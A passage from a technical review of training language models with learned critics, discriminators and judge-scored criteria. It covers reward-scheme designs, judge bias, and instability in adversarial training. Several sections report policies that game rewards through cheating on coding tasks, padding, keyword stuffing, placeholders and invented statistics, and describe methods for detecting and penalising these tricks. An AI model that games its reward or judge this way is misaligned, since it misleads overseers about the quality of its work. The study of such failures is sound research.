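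The experiments by Cai and colleagues can't show whether this happens in practice. Their expert answers on the puzzles and in mathematics were always correct, so no policy could have done better than the expert. Countdown-Code provides a little evidence, since the policy cheated in 1 percent of cases, while 10 percent of its demonstrations contained cheating. A perfect discriminator would have rewarded cheating until the two rates matched. Perhaps cheating had become so rare among the sampled answers that training had almost no examples of it to reinforce.

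Adding a separate check to the reward lets a policy surpass the expert on whatever that check measures. For example, a policy can pass more tests than the programmers it imitates, while the discriminator limits only its style to their level.

A ceiling can also protect against overoptimization. Wiliński and colleagues trained one policy to maximize its helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and another to match GPT-5.1's answers on features that included those scores. Both started from the supervised model, which had a win rate of 79.0 percent. Maximizing the scores lowered the win rate to 73.8 percent, while matching raised it to 85.8 percent. With Gemma 3 4B as the policy, however, maximizing reached 75.9 percent and matching only 61.8 percent.

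### What a win rate against human poems can show

GPT-5 preferred poems from Cai and colleagues' largest policy to the human originals in 25.0 percent of cases. The policy's reward did not use GPT-5, so the policy could not learn GPT-5's preferences directly. Its large lead over supervised training is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 rates the policy's poems above the supervised model's.

The win rate is weaker evidence about how the poems compare with human ones. GPT-5 wrote each prompt from the original poem, then judged how well the original and the policy's poem followed it. This could favor the original, because the prompt describes it, or the policy's poem, because it was written to fit the prompt. GPT-5 may also have recognized some of the originals, which have long been online. Even a 50 percent win rate would mean only that GPT-5 favored neither side overall, while readers of poetry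 might strongly prefer one.

A win rate also compares one pair of poems at a time, so it can't show that a policy keeps writing the same poem. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the policy with the highest win rate also had the narrowest range of stories. They found this by having GPT-5.5 label 200 stories from each policy for 15 features, such as genre, tone and ending, and comparing the mix of labels with that of human stories. Cai and colleagues report no such measure for the poems.

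## Critics that write feedback or criteria and are scored by a judge model

Several groups have built critics for writing tasks that have neither a validator nor demonstrations. The critics write feedback on a draft or the criteria for grading it, and a judge model scores the result.

These critics cooperate with the policy. They earn reward when their feedback helps the policy, or their criteria stay in use when they separate better answers from worse ones. Both models can therefore do well at once. *RLAC* instead sets up a zero-sum game, in which the critic earns 1 exactly when the policy earns 0. Cooperation removes a safeguard, because a cooperative critic gains nothing by exposing an answer that only looks good if the judge already scores it highly, while an adversarial critic is rewarded for exposing it.

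### Feedback that the policy can act on

Before training any models, Kim and colleagues tested whether larger critics lead to better revisions, using 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a benchmark of practical and creative writing. They kept the draft and the revising model the same and replaced a critic of 8 billion parameters with one of 32 or 70 billion. On a 10-point scale, a judge model rated the larger critics' feedback 0.10 to 0.33 points higher, but the revisions improved by at most 0.15 points. When they kept the feedback the same and used a larger model to revise the draft, the revisions improved by 0.31 to 0.56 points.

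A martial-arts story shows why better feedback may not help. The smaller critic asked for a former rival and a stronger mentor, and Qwen3-8B made most of these changes. The larger critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. The judge rated this feedback higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but Qwen3-8B adopted only isolated pieces of it. Its score for following the feedback was 3.50 with the larger critic, compared with 8.75 with the smaller one.

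Kim and colleagues therefore train the critic for one particular policy, with a reward called TAISCORE (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score). The judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the whole exchange and first assesses whether the feedback was valid, whether the revision followed it, whether the targeted weakness improved, and whether everything stayed faithful to the instruction. It then gives an overall score, which is the critic's reward.

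The critic can earn reward for unhelpful feedback if the judge isn't given the draft, the feedback and the revision together. A judge given only the draft and the feedback could reward advice that the policy can't carry out. Without the feedback, it could reward the critic when the policy ignored the advice and improved the text in some other way.

The policy and the critic both start as Qwen3-8B, and one round of training works as follows:

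1. The policy writes a draft, and the critic writes four different pieces of feedback on it.
2. The policy revises the same draft four times, using one piece of feedback each time.
3. The judge scores the four attempts, and a GRPO update trains the critic.
4. The updated critic comments on another set of drafts, and the policy revises them.
5. The judge compares each revision with its draft without seeing the feedback. A DPO update then trains the policy on 2,000 pairs in which the revision won.

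The four attempts in step 2 share a draft and a policy, so their scores differ mainly because of the feedback. GRPO also avoids a problem that arose in an earlier paper, *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which first trained its critic with PPO. The value estimator's predictions were unstable, apparently because a critique's worth depends on its whole text and is hard to assign to parts of it.

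Step 5 trains the policy to write first drafts that resemble its own revisions, so the finished policy no longer needs the critic. The full method repeats the round three times.

### How much the trained critic adds

The table gives the policy's scores after training with feedback from different critics. The HelloBench scores are from its tests of long creative text, and the last column is the percentage of key points that research reports covered.

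| Source of feedback | WritingBench | HelloBench | Key points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.33 | 39.14 | 71.93 |
| Frozen gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 | 50.93 | 73.46 |
| 8B critic rewarded for good feedback | 75.18 | 49.75 | 74.19 |
| 8B critic rewarded for good revisions | 75.63 | 45.14 | 74.37 |
| 8B critic trained with TAISCORE | 75.96 | 53.78 | 75.21 |
| The same, co-trained with the policy | 76.72 | 54.62 | 76.14 |

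With co-training, the WritingBench score rose by 4.39 points. A frozen critic accounted for 3.08 points of that gain, training a much smaller critic added 0.55, and co-training added the last 0.76. The standard deviations on WritingBench are only about 0.1, but they come from sampling one trained policy three times, so they leave out the variation between training runs. On HelloBench, the standard deviations are about 2 points, and the difference between the last two rows is well below that.

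Some of the 0.76 points may come from fresher training drafts rather than the critic's continued learning. The co-trained policy received its 6,000 preference pairs in three batches, each built from its own latest drafts. The other policies received 6,000 pairs in a single update, all built from the untrained policy's drafts. The experiment has no run that combines three policy updates with a frozen critic, so it can't separate the two effects.

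The evidence that the content of the feedback matters is clearer. When the untrained policy revised its drafts using the trained critic's feedback, its WritingBench score rose by 2.78 points. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the feedback so that each draft received comments meant for another, the score rose by only 0.55 points, less than the 0.97-point gain from revising with no feedback.

They also trained critics for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, then used their feedback to train Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B scored 74.62 and 75.08 with these critics, compared with 75.96 with the critic trained for it. Both did worse than the frozen 120-billion-parameter model, so the small critic's advantage over that model depended on training the critic for the policy that would receive its feedback.

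Three students compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which system wrote them. By majority vote, they preferred answers from the policy trained with the TAISCORE critic to those from the untrained policy by 42 to 3, and to those from the policy trained with the frozen critic by 35 to 7. They preferred the co-trained policy's answers to those of the policy trained in a single stage by 36 to 5. The remaining cases were ties or had no majority. These preferences are stronger evidence for co-training than the small difference in benchmark scores, but they don't separate the effect of the adapting critic from that of the fresh drafts.

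### Criteria that enter and leave during training

A critic can also write criteria that a judge applies to every answer to a prompt. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *DR Tulu* to train an 8-billion-parameter policy that searches the web and scientific papers and writes reports with citations. GPT-4.1 writes the criteria and GPT-4.1-mini applies them. Neither model's weights change, so the reward adapts only through the list of criteria.

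Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results for each question and writes initial criteria that stay in use throughout. At each training step, it reads the policy's new answers and the documents the policy found, then proposes more criteria. Positive criteria describe a strength or relevant finding that the list doesn't yet cover, and negative criteria describe a fault, such as copying retrieved passages word for word to make the citations look accurate.

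The judge gives each criterion $c_k$ a mark $J(c_k, y)$ of 0, 0.5 or 1 for answer $y$. With weights $w_k$, which can be negative, the answer's score is

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, J(c_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

After scoring a group of answers, the method drops any added criterion on which every answer received the same mark. It ranks the remaining criteria by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps a fixed number from the top.

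The first rule follows from GRPO's comparison of answers within a group. A criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to every score, so it can't move any answer above or below the average. *RuACT* (2026) points out that giving such a criterion more weight doesn't help, and instead refines it until it distinguishes between answers again.

The ranking rule can favor criteria that separate answers without measuring quality. If marks are all 0 or 1, the standard deviation reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the answers pass. It is 0.3 when one answer in ten passes or fails, so the rule ranks a criterion that catches a rare but serious mistake below one that catches a common minor mistake. A criterion so vague that the judge marks it at random would rank near the top. The permanent criteria reduce this problem because they stay in use whatever their standard deviation.

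Reinforcement learning raised the policy's average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9, after supervised training, to 65.6. The changing criteria account for a small part of this gain. Leaving them out lowered scores by up to 2 points in a comparison on three of the benchmarks, although the gap widened as training went on. Basing the criteria on search results also helped. In 500-step runs with fixed criteria, which started from an average of 54.7, the average rose to 56.7 with criteria based on search results, 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote from memory, and 54.8 with a single general instruction.

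The main advantage of criteria that change is that they can cover faults nobody expected. Shao and colleagues trained the policy on a single request to write a survey paper about a technique for combining search with text generation. Some answers contained Python code, a known habit of Qwen models. A list of criteria written in advance would be unlikely to forbid code in a survey paper. GPT-4.1 added a penalty for irrelevant code to the changing criteria, and such answers became less common.

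### Rewriting the whole scoring system

Adding a criterion against a flaw may not be enough to stop a model from producing it. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reward also depends on how the judge marks each criterion and how the marks are combined. Suppose an article averages 0.8 on six criteria but contains invented statistics. If it gets 0 on a new seventh criterion against inventing facts, its average falls to 0.69, which may still be the best score in the group. Multiplying the original score by a penalty factor of 0.4 would lower it to 0.32.

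EvoRS represents the whole reward calculation as a directed acyclic graph (a flow chart without loops), called a Reward-DAG. Some nodes contain criteria and a way of marking answers against them, such as a grade between 0 and 1, a checklist, or deductions for flaws. Other nodes combine the marks by averaging or multiplying them. Qwen3.5-27B does the marking and never changes. A separate agent based on GPT-5.4 can edit the graph but doesn't score answers.

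The agent reviews the graph after every five policy updates, using recent answers and the marks that each node gave them. It looks for three problems:

- answers that earn high scores through tricks
- faults or strengths that no node measures
- scores so close together that GRPO has little to learn from

If the evidence doesn't point to a clear cause, the graph stays as it is. Otherwise the agent drafts several small edits. The system rescores the same recent answers with the current graph and with each edited one. An edit takes effect only if it corrects the problem without disturbing the scores of good answers or making the scores of different answers more alike.

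In the writing experiment, the agent started with a one-node graph. At step 15 it began multiplying the reward by a penalty for leftovers such as unfilled placeholders and word-count tags. At step 50 it proposed a harsher penalty for padding, but the system rejected the edit because rescoring showed it would push the scores closer together. *AMARIS* (2026) uses a related procedure in which a model inspects answers for tricks such as keyword stuffing, then decides whether a criterion needs a patch or a higher standard.

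Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 120 steps on writing and on roleplay, in which the model plays a character over many turns. They averaged the grades of three judge models that took no part in training. Another model counted predefined tricks, such as invented authority or claims to have met the word limit. RLER in the table is Shao and colleagues' method, adapted to these tasks.

| Reward | Writing score | Writing with tricks (%) | Roleplay score | Roleplay turns with tricks (%) | Repeated sentences in roleplay (%) |
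|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 54.9 | 7.7 | 60.9 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Fixed criteria for the task | 56.3 | 13.8 | 59.9 | 7.4 | 10.9 |
| Fixed criteria for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7 | 60.0 | 8.5 | 15.8 |
| Changing criteria (RLER) | 56.2 | 11.0 | 59.6 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Pairwise comparisons (OpenRS) | 56.4 | 10.1 | 58.6 | 8.8 | 13.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5 | 65.7 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

EvoRS beat fixed criteria for each prompt on 502 writing tasks and lost on 463, a small difference that could easily be chance. In roleplay, it won 145 comparisons and lost 49. The drop in repeated sentences supports the roleplay result, because counting them doesn't depend on a judge model's preferences. With the larger Qwen3-8B as the policy, the roleplay gain over the untrained model shrank from 4.8 points to 1.8.

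Training a model on roleplay with fixed criteria for each prompt raised the score for playing the character faithfully by 2.0 points but lowered the score for story quality by 4.8. The judges' comments cited circular dialogue and scenes that did not advance the story.

Li and colleagues trained a new policy with the final graph from an EvoRS run fixed from the start. Although this graph contains every correction that the agent kept, the new policy scored 56.3 on writing and 60.6 on roleplay, slightly below the untrained policy in roleplay. When the agent could change only the criteria, the scores were 56.6 and 61.2.

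The final graph included what GPT-5.4 had contributed about good writing, so that knowledge alone doesn't explain the advantage of EvoRS. The known tricks don't explain it either, since they appeared in 5.4 percent of writing answers with the fixed graph, fewer than with EvoRS. Perhaps corrections made for a policy late in training don't suit one early in training. The policy also had 120 updates to exploit gaps in the fixed graph, whereas EvoRS reviewed its graph after every five updates.

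EvoRS took an average of 802 seconds per training step, including the agent's work, compared with 511 for fixed criteria covering the whole task.

### A critic that practices on checkable answers

The marking model in EvoRS is not trained to correct its mistakes. The Chinese company Moonshot AI took a different approach with Kimi K2, a large language model released in July 2025. K2 judges its own answers to prompts that have no checkable result, such as a request for a research report, the example in the Kimi K2 announcement.

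According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), Moonshot first trained K2 on a mixture of public and in-house preference data so that it could judge answers competently. K2 then answered a wide range of prompts, and another copy of K2 compared pairs of these answers using three sets of criteria. The core set covered the main qualities Moonshot wanted, including clarity and relevance.

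Training also continually updates the critic using prompts with checkable answers. If the critic prefers a wrong solution to a right one, the answer key shows the mistake and an update can correct it. The updated critic then judges essays as well. *kimi K2*, an online overview, describes this as grounding subjective judgments in verifiable performance. The outside information thus comes from a verifier, but on different tasks from those that need the critic's judgment.

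This works only to the extent that the critic's skill on problems with answer keys transfers to free-form text. Practice at finding errors in proofs might help it notice a gap in an essay's argument, but is less likely to help with a lifeless story. Training with an answer key also can't correct a preference for flowery prose, because that preference has no effect on which solution is right. Since K2 is both writer and judge, it may also favor the kind of prose it tends to write.

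Some tasks outside free-form writing come with a score, which avoids this problem. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic alongside an agent that acts in simulated environments. The critic's prompt includes the official final score and instructs it to base its advice strictly on that information.

### Whether the policy learns to please the judge

In the method of Kim and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B scores the critic's feedback and also chooses the policy's preference pairs. If it scored ornate prose too highly, the critic could earn reward by recommending more ornament, the policy would add it, and the revisions would beat the drafts. Hiding the feedback when the judge compares drafts with revisions prevents it from favoring a revision merely for following advice, but can't correct the judge's bias toward ornate prose.

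To test whether the reward depended on this judge, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions, four for each of 200 prompts. When neither judge scored a pair of revisions as tied, they agreed on the better one 77.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They shared a top choice for 89.5 percent of prompts, but the calculation allows joint winners, which makes a shared choice more likely by chance. If each judge had picked two winners out of four at random, they would have shared at least one 83 percent of the time.

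A more serious limitation is that all 800 revisions came from untrained models, so the test can't rule out reward hacking later in training. Repeating it with the co-trained critic and policy would be more informative. The benchmark results and the human comparison are better evidence, since they use other judges and assess trained policies. They suggest that three rounds did not produce serious hacking. A longer run still might not be safe, since the decline that Yang and colleagues measured on medical questions began late.

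In a possible sign of hacking, Shao and colleagues found that the training runs with the highest rewards did not always produce the best policies on outside benchmarks. They suggest that a policy may learn preferences specific to the training judge, though a mismatch between the training criteria and the benchmarks could have the same effect. A strong judge was not essential, at least for the first 1,000 steps. When Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, both wrote the criteria and acted as judge, the average score rose by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models.

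The three judges in the EvoRS experiment disagreed about how much writing had improved. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose from 60.6 for the untrained policy to 63.8 for EvoRS, and GLM-5.2's rose from 54.2 to 57.2, but GPT-5.6-Terra's rose only from 49.8 to 50.0. For the policy trained with fixed criteria for the whole task, GPT-5.6-Terra's score was 0.8 points lower than for the untrained policy, while the other two judges' scores were more than 2 points higher. The policies may have learned a style that the Qwen judge shares with DeepSeek and GLM, or GPT-5.6-Terra may be a stricter judge. In roleplay, all three judges scored EvoRS at least 4 points higher than the untrained policy.

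An agent that rewrites criteria can stop a trick only if it detects the trick and the judge can recognize it. The EvoRS agent could penalize placeholders because Qwen3.5-27B can find them when a criterion mentions them. A criterion that penalizes invented statistics won't stop plausible ones if the judge can't tell them from real ones.

Padding is also hard to control because most criteria reward an answer for what it contains, so a policy can add material that might meet one more criterion. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses this kind of reward hacking by using a judge to grade coverage, correctness and necessity separately. An answer gets the top grade for necessity only if removing any part would noticeably weaken it. A padded answer therefore loses that grade, provided that the judge can tell which parts are unnecessary.

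## Why the policy and the critic can chase each other in circles

When Damani and colleagues let a discriminator read whole stories, the policy's stories swung between long and short. Each change in the policy altered what the discriminator learned, which in turn altered what the policy was rewarded for. Ordinary training reduces one fixed loss, so small enough gradient steps make progress. Here the two models push the same quantity in opposite directions, so each can improve by its own measure without the pair getting closer to converging.

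### The simplest game that never settles

Let $x$ be the amount by which the policy's stories exceed the average human length, and $y$ the penalty that the critic puts on each unit of excess. A negative $x$ means that the stories are too short, and a negative $y$ means that the critic rewards length. The total penalty is $xy$. The policy reduces it, and the critic increases it, because a larger penalty separates the policy's stories from human ones:

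$$\min_x \max_y \; xy$$

The only point of balance is $x = y = 0$. The slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the direction of $x$ and $x$ in the direction of $y$, so if both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\, x_t$$

Squaring both equations and adding them gives the squared distance from the balance point. The cross terms cancel, leaving

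$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1.01. The players complete a full turn in about 63 steps and end it 37 percent further out than they began.

Suppose the stories start out too long and the critic is neutral about length. The critic begins to penalize length, and the policy writes shorter stories. When they reach the human average, the penalty is at its highest, so the policy keeps shortening them. The critic then lowers the penalty and eventually starts to reward length, but by then the stories are far too short. Reducing the step size to 0.01 slows the growth of these swings to about 3 percent per cycle but doesn't stop it. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) traces this result back to a 1983 book by Nemirovski and Yudin.

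*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) showed that the order of the steps matters. If the critic moves after the policy and responds to the new $x$, the players circle the balance point forever at roughly the same distance, though their average position approaches it. The paper also describes a method that converges, called extrapolation. Each player takes a trial step, measures the slope there, and uses that slope for the real step from the original position. Each real step multiplies the squared distance to the balance point by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$, or 0.9901 for a step size $\eta$ of 0.1. Extrapolation takes two gradient computations per step, though a variant needs only one because it reuses the previous gradient.

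### What researchers proved about GANs

A very small GAN behaves almost exactly like the $xy$ game. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) considered real data that consist of a single value, 0. The generator outputs one number, and the discriminator multiplies its input by an adjustable slope. Even with infinitely small steps, the generator's output and the discriminator's slope circle the solution at a constant distance. The slope is at its steepest when the output reaches 0, so it pushes the output past 0, and nothing in the objective draws the slope back to zero. Giving the discriminator more updates than the generator, or a different learning rate, did not make training converge.

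GAN training does converge in some cases. Nagarajan and Kolter had proved in 2017 that it does so when the data and the generator's outputs are spread smoothly over the whole space, the learning rate is small, and training starts close enough to the solution. Mescheder and colleagues showed that this can fail when the data occupy only a thin slice of the space, as natural images probably do. They found that two changes restore convergence near the solution. One is to add random noise to the images. The other is to penalize the discriminator for reacting strongly to small changes in its input:

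$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\nabla D\|^2\,\big]$$

Here $\nabla D$ is the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to the image. In the $xy$ game, the same penalty subtracts $\frac{\gamma}{2}y^2$ from the critic's objective. With steps of 0.1, the squared distance then changes by an average factor of $1.01 - 0.1\gamma$ per step, so even a weak penalty, with $\gamma$ just above 0.1, turns the spiral inward. In experiments on large image collections, training without the penalty quickly collapsed to producing only a few kinds of image, while training with it stayed stable.

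### What carries over to language models

The circular feedback can also arise outside image generation and between nonlinear players. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) found cycles in games whose players act through nonlinear functions, as neural networks do. With sigmoid functions, steps of finite size could drive the players away from the solution.

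The effect of update order may carry over too. In RARO, the method of Cai and colleagues, one model plays both policy and critic. The method collects the rewards for both roles and then makes a single update, like the simultaneous steps in the $xy$ game. Chi and colleagues, who trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, update the policy and the discriminator in turn. Neither paper compares the two orders.

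The penalty on the discriminator's gradient does not carry over directly from images to text. It limits how much the discriminator's score changes when an image changes slightly, but a policy trained with GRPO or DPO learns only from scores of finished texts or preferences between them, and never receives that gradient. The convergence proofs also assume exact gradients and a start near the solution, whereas GRPO estimates its gradient from 8 or 16 answers per prompt and the policy usually starts far from the expert.

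In the $xy$ game, the policy's steps shrink as the critic's penalty approaches zero. GRPO can cause a further problem if it divides rewards by their standard deviation. A group of answers with tiny differences in reward then produces advantages as large as a group with big differences, so the policy's steps don't shrink as the critic's preference fades. Cai and colleagues and Damani and colleagues leave out the division, while Chi and colleagues keep it.

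The policy and the critic should be less prone to circling when a validator backs the critic. In *RLAC*, the critic names one fact in a biography and a tool checks it, so a biography without errors passes whichever fact the critic names. The critic therefore can't push the policy away from the solution, the way the discriminator does in the example of Mescheder and colleagues. Until the policy writes biographies without errors, it could still cycle among kinds of error, such as wrong dates and wrong job titles, if the critic concentrated on one kind at a time.

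### Forgetting old tricks

The critic in the $xy$ game has only one number to adjust, so it can't penalize long and short stories at once. A neural network can learn to recognize many faults, but it tends to lose old skills as it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a policy ends every poem with a rhetorical question until the critic learns to spot the habit, and then switches to opening every poem with the weather. If the critic trains only on the current poems, it no longer sees rhetorical questions from the policy, and later updates can erase what it learned about them. The policy can then earn reward with rhetorical questions again.

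Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, illustrated this cycle with data that formed eight clusters in a ring. The generator produced points in only one cluster. Once the discriminator learned to recognize them as generated, the generator moved to another cluster, and it continued clockwise until it returned to the first. By then, the discriminator had lost its ability to recognize generated points there. Both this paper and *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) attribute the loss to training the discriminator on generated samples from only the current generator.

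Liang and colleagues tried to keep the discriminator from forgetting earlier samples without storing them. They estimated how much each weight had contributed to recognizing those samples, then penalized changes to the important weights. The penalty gradually discounted the earliest versions of the discriminator because they had been poor. The method improved the generation of both images and short captions. The more common remedy, which they credit to a 2017 paper by Shrivastava and colleagues, is to fill half of each discriminator batch with old generated samples, whose "fake" labels remain correct. Liang and colleagues objected that this leaves room for only half as many current samples.

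### Cycling in RARO

Cai and colleagues saw the same cycle in a language model. Half of the answer pairs used to train RARO's critic come from a replay buffer of all earlier answers. When the researchers removed the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing violently after about 300 steps. They concluded that the policy was rotating through a set of tricks, each of which fooled the critic for a while. Eventually the critic labeled nearly every pair a tie, and learning stopped.

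On the DeepMath problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 41.3 percent with the buffer and 35.4 percent without it, a gap a little over twice its standard error. Without the buffer, the model did no better than with supervised training, which reached 35.7 percent. Removing the buffer also lowered accuracy more than removing any other single component of the method. The comparison may understate the damage, because the researchers tested the checkpoint with the best validation score from each run, which could come from before the collapse.

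The buffer did not prevent oscillation in poetry. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the rewards of both roles rose and fell throughout training. The validation score also fluctuated but trended upward overall. The reported win rate of 25.0 percent against human poems therefore comes from a checkpoint chosen at a high point, and a run stopped at an arbitrary step might have done worse.

The rewards on Countdown puzzles and mathematics were stable, probably because the expert's answers were always correct, so correctness remained a useful clue for the critic. Poems offer no such fixed clue. Cai and colleagues suggest that the critic may overfit to temporary quirks in the policy's poems, as strong discriminators do with images. They also suggest that some of the oscillation may be harmless movement between equally good styles. The rewards alone can't distinguish this movement from overfitting.

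### Buffers, KL penalties and update rates

A replay buffer lets the critic keep training on the policy's old tricks without training the policy on outdated answers. RARO uses the stored answers only to build pairs for the critic, which judges each pair anew and receives a reward for that verdict. The policy's part of the update uses only answers it has just written.

The buffer helps prevent forgetting, but it does not stop the circling in the $xy$ game, where mixing old values of $x$ into the critic's update would only delay its response and make the spiral grow faster. A buffer helps when the critic has enough capacity to guard against old and new tricks at the same time.

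How far back the buffer reaches also affects how often the critic trains on old tricks. If training samples evenly from all earlier answers, a trick that the policy used for only 20 steps makes up about 7 percent of the buffer at step 300 and 2 percent at step 1,000, so the critic still trains on it, but less and less often. A buffer of recent answers gives more weight to current tricks but eventually drops the old ones. Damani and colleagues combine the two, taking half of each discriminator batch from the most recent answers and half from a random sample of everything so far. Fanconi and colleagues, who train a critic on worked solutions, keep good and bad solutions in separate buffers.

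A KL penalty steadies the policy by pulling it toward a reference model. In the $xy$ game, let the reference model write stories with an excess length of $x_0$. The policy's step becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\big(y_t + \beta(x_t - x_0)\big)$$

With steps of 0.1, any $\beta$ slightly above 0.1 makes the players converge to $x = 0$ and $y = \beta x_0$. The policy reaches the human length even though its reference model doesn't, because the critic's permanent penalty on length cancels the pull toward that model. If the critic's reward is limited to between 0 and 1, it may be unable to cancel a strong pull, and the policy would then stop short of the human length.

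Damani and colleagues found that Llama models needed a KL penalty to train stably on stories, while their Qwen models needed none for program repair or number puzzles. In *RLAC*, whose reference model changes every round, the policy could still drift back to an old trick over several rounds.

The third remedy is to control how fast the policy and the discriminator learn relative to each other, which researchers have done in opposite ways. Fanconi and colleagues update the discriminator several times for each policy update, because a single update left it lagging behind and made its rewards noisy. They also cap the reward for each token so that a very confident discriminator can't cause an extreme update. Damani and colleagues instead limit the discriminator's updates. They train it alone for the first 20 steps, then update it only when its accuracy on the latest answers falls below 80 percent.

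RARO balances the policy and the critic by weighting each role's part of the loss. In tests on poetry with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the validation score was 66.2 when the policy had a third of the total weight, 68.8 with two thirds and 64.0 with four fifths, so the method tolerates a fairly wide range of weights.

The table summarizes the safeguards in four methods, including the one by Ma and colleagues described below.

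| Method | Old answers in the critic's training | Relative speed of learning | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues (RARO) | Half, from all earlier steps | Separate loss weights for the two roles | 0.001 |
| Damani and colleagues | Half recent, half from all steps so far | Discriminator pauses at 80% accuracy | 0.001 for stories, otherwise none |
| Chi and colleagues (GAD) | None | Joint warm-up, models of equal size | 0.001 |
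| Ma and colleagues | Half, from about the last 16 steps | As in GAD | 0.001 |

None of these safeguards guarantees convergence. Damani and colleagues write that they reduced the instability through engineering but did not eliminate it.

### Training the discriminator on earlier answers

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of old answers by adding a buffer of them to GAD, the method of Chi and colleagues, and changing nothing else. The discriminator trains on the policy's answers as negatives, and the researchers call old ones that stay in use persistent negatives.

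The reward depends on which negatives the discriminator sees. In GAD, the ideal score is $\log(p/\pi)$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $\pi$ the current policy's, so the ideal reward changes with every update. Ma and colleagues put a mixture $q$ of current and earlier answers in place of $\pi$, with $h$ for the distribution of the earlier ones:

$$q = (1-\rho)\,\pi + \rho\, h$$

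In the paper's example, $\rho$ is 0.5, so the discriminator trains on an equal mix of current and earlier policy answers. The teacher gives answers of type A 80 percent of the time and type B 20 percent of the time, while the current policy does the reverse. If the policy answers were all current, the ideal discriminator would score A above B by $\log 16$, or 2.77. If the earlier answers were half A and half B, the mixture is 35 percent A and 65 percent B, and the gap shrinks to 2.01. The discriminator still scores A higher, but its scores change less in response to the policy's latest shift.

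With only two types of answer, the change in reward shown in the example would not change the policy's update, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any change in the size of the gap between the two scores. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that old answers affect the policy only if they change the order of the scores or their relative spacing, which requires at least three different scores.

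Old answers also introduce a bias. Suppose the policy in the example improves until it matches the teacher exactly. A discriminator trained only on current answers would then score A and B equally. With the old answers still in the mixture, it would score A above B by 0.77 and push the policy past the teacher's 80 percent. This is the delay that makes the spiral in the $xy$ game grow. Ma and colleagues prove that the mixture makes the learned reward more accurate on average if it reduces random error by more than the squared bias it adds. They assume this condition holds and do not measure it. Their buffer holds only 4,096 comparisons, about 16 steps' worth in a run of 748, which keeps the bias small but also means the buffer can't protect against a trick that returns after 50 steps.

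The buffer stores each old answer together with its prompt and the teacher's answer. Old comparisons replace half of each batch of 256, so both methods give the discriminator the same amount of training. The teacher data were about 192,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat. The researchers trained each pair of policies from the same warm-up checkpoint and repeated this with three random seeds. Three judge models graded the answers on four sets of prompts. The table gives the average score over the four sets, where 50 means equal to a reference answer.

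| Policy | Judge | Untrained | Supervised training | GAD | GAD with old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

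Adding a buffer of old answers takes almost no extra computation, and it improved the average by 1 to 2 points. The new method led in all 24 combinations of policy, judge and prompt set, but these are not independent tests, since the judges graded the same answers. For the Qwen policy, the buffer improved on GAD by at least as much as GAD had improved on supervised training.

Whether the improvement came from preventing cycles is less clear. In one run, the researchers measured the discriminator's accuracy before each update, meaning how often it scored the teacher's answer above the current policy's. Accuracy fell below 0.5 six times with GAD and once with the buffer, and its standard deviation over time fell from 0.087 to 0.068. Six dips in 748 updates is few, so having fewer of them may not explain the better grades. Each discriminator also faced a different policy, so a steadier policy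 could also have produced these figures. Average accuracy was about 0.9 for both. Under the rule of Damani and colleagues, these discriminators would rarely have trained, which suggests that the right balance between the two models varies from task to task.

### Loss of variety

A policy can also settle on too few kinds of answers. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples. If the policy now writes a certain kind of good story only once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight samples will include one less than 1 percent of the time. The critic may rate such stories highly, but the policy will almost never receive that reward. A validator doesn't prevent this, because a biography that repeats the same few safe facts in the same order passes every check.

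A discriminator should counteract this, since an answer the policy overuses becomes easy to recognize. But it may only push the policy from one narrow habit to the next. Liang and colleagues' generator visited all eight clusters over time but never covered more than a small part of the ring at once. A policy trained this way could keep whatever habit it had when training stopped.

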